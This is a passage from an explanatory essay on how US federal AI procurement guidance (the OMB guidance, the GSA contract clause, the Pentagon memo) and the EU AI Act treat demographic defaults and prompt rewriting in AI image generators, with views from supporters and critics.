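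It is unclear how these principles apply to a picture of a doctor. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for factual information or analysis, and someone who wants a doctor for a poster is asking for neither. That principle fits historical pictures much better. The neutrality principle is more relevant, but it does not define which mix of people would be neutral.

The word "intentionally" also matters. An instruction to vary the race of each person is clearly intentional. A default that nobody planned, such as the 94% share of women that Balestri found for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, might not break the rule. A vendor that corrected this skew could therefore face more scrutiny than one that left it alone.

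The order told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. It also told the office to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. On one reading, a vendor could keep a diversity instruction if users could easily see it. But the sentence that bans manipulating responses contains no such exception, so an agency might reject the instruction even after the vendor disclosed it.

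The phrase "readily accessible to the end user" is also unclear. A revised prompt that a developer can retrieve through an API is not readily accessible to an official using a chat app. A document the vendor sends to a purchasing department may not reach that official either.

### What the budget office asks for

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, turned the order into guidance for agencies. It partly covers image tools. An agency buying a system that generates images or voices must use the guidance "where practicable" to decide what documents to request. National security systems are exempt, but the office encourages agencies to apply the guidance to them too.

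Agencies must also ask about any language model that a vendor has built into another product. Many image generators use one to rewrite prompts. An agency buying such a tool could reasonably ask for that language model's system prompt, even if it decided that the guidance did not cover the image model itself.

The guidance sets a minimum level of disclosure and a higher one that agencies can choose if they need more assurance. The levels differ greatly in what they could reveal about steering.

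| Level | What the agency requests | What it could show about steering |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | An acceptable use policy, user guides and a way to send feedback | Little or nothing |
| Minimum | A model, system or data card | Only what the vendor chose to include |
| Enhanced | System prompts | Instructions to the rewriter |
| Enhanced | Training steps that affect accuracy | Possibly some post-training |
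| Enhanced | Results and methods of bias tests | Measured defaults, if the vendor tested them |
| Enhanced | Filters, prompts or fine-tuning added by a reseller | Steering by a company other than the developer |

A vendor could meet the minimum without disclosing any steering. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, has no section on demographic defaults. The enhanced level is more promising because it covers both training and test results. But the guidance's example of a bias test is a set of paired prompts on political topics. An agency that copied it would learn nothing about the race or gender of people in generated images.

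The documents go to the agency, and no one is required to publish them. Ordinary users would benefit only if a vendor decided to give everyone the same information. The guidance expires after two years, on 11 December 2027, unless the budget office extends it.

According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the guidance reads more like the government's rules for high-risk contracts than like the order. The word "woke" appears only in the order's title. The budget office also left "such as DEI" out of its version of the neutrality principle, although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had described DEI as the order's main target.

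### The rules in late 2026

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on applying the guidance to its contracts. Negotiations were harder over a standard clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government.

GSA published a first draft in March and a revised one on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised draft. Their complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" and the treatment of open-source AI.

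The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed most mentions of the principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity. They have seven days to report a material change that makes the output substantially more biased. The government can also run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

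Under these tests, an agency could call an image generator biased if it drew only white doctors when a prompt didn't specify race. If the vendor changed the default to produce more varied doctors, another official could call the result unsolicited ideological content, especially given the order's definition of DEI. GSA has not set a target that defines which result is acceptable.

The clause may not cover every image generator. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists the covered systems as language models, chatbots, AI agents, document tools and similar systems in which a language model is "a material feature". A chat product that also generates images would seem to qualify, but it is less certain that a separate image model with a small prompt rewriter in front of it would.

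The Pentagon still uses the older terms. In a memo dated 20 October, one day after GSA's clause took effect, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for requesting documents from vendors and for writing the principles into contracts. Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same image tool to the Pentagon and through GSA may therefore have to meet two differently worded standards.

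### What supporters and critics argue

The order argues that agencies need reliable information, and that a model trained to serve a social agenda will be less accurate as a result. It covers only federal purchasing because, it says, the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market. The Gemini pictures give the argument about accuracy some support, since a government archive or museum could not use a generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. A buyer may also reasonably want to know what instructions a vendor has added.

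The argument is weaker for open prompts. The race of the Founding Fathers is known, but no fact determines the race of an unspecified doctor. If accuracy means matching the profession's demographics, the order would require steering in many cases, because uncorrected models often exaggerate the real imbalance. "Manipulation of racial or sexual representation" could then make the pictures more accurate.

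Critics mostly object to the vagueness of the rules. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" when GSA removed the principles (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Tillipman said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and in contracts. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

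Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly worries that an administration could interpret the "reasonable efforts" wording broadly to advance a political agenda, but thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for abuse than the drafts did. GSA kept the original requirement that contractors provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks.

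The critics' concern applies especially to image defaults. A vendor cannot show that it meets a standard of neutrality without a target, and the government can suspend its product if officials disagree. The vendor's safest response might be to stop making visible corrections, or to move them from the system prompt to the weights, where a buyer would find them harder to see. Either response would undermine the transparency the order calls for.

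### What the EU requires

Among the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, those specific to generated images concern labelling. Article 50 requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions. A correctly marked picture of a doctor meets these requirements however often the system draws doctors as women, and even if a rewriter added "a young man" to the prompt.

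Other parts of the Act are more relevant to steering. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can include large image models, must document their training methods, their main design choices, what they designed the model to optimise and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases in the training data. This documentation could cover preference training, which a system prompt would not reveal. Companies must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

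OpenAI already uses the kind of technology that labelling rules call for. It adds an invisible watermark called SynthID and C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. These can show that a picture came from an AI system, but not why it shows a particular person. A vendor could add the revised prompt to the metadata, which would let anyone who received the picture check what the rewriter had written. That would also expose details of the user's request, so a record that only the user could open would be better.
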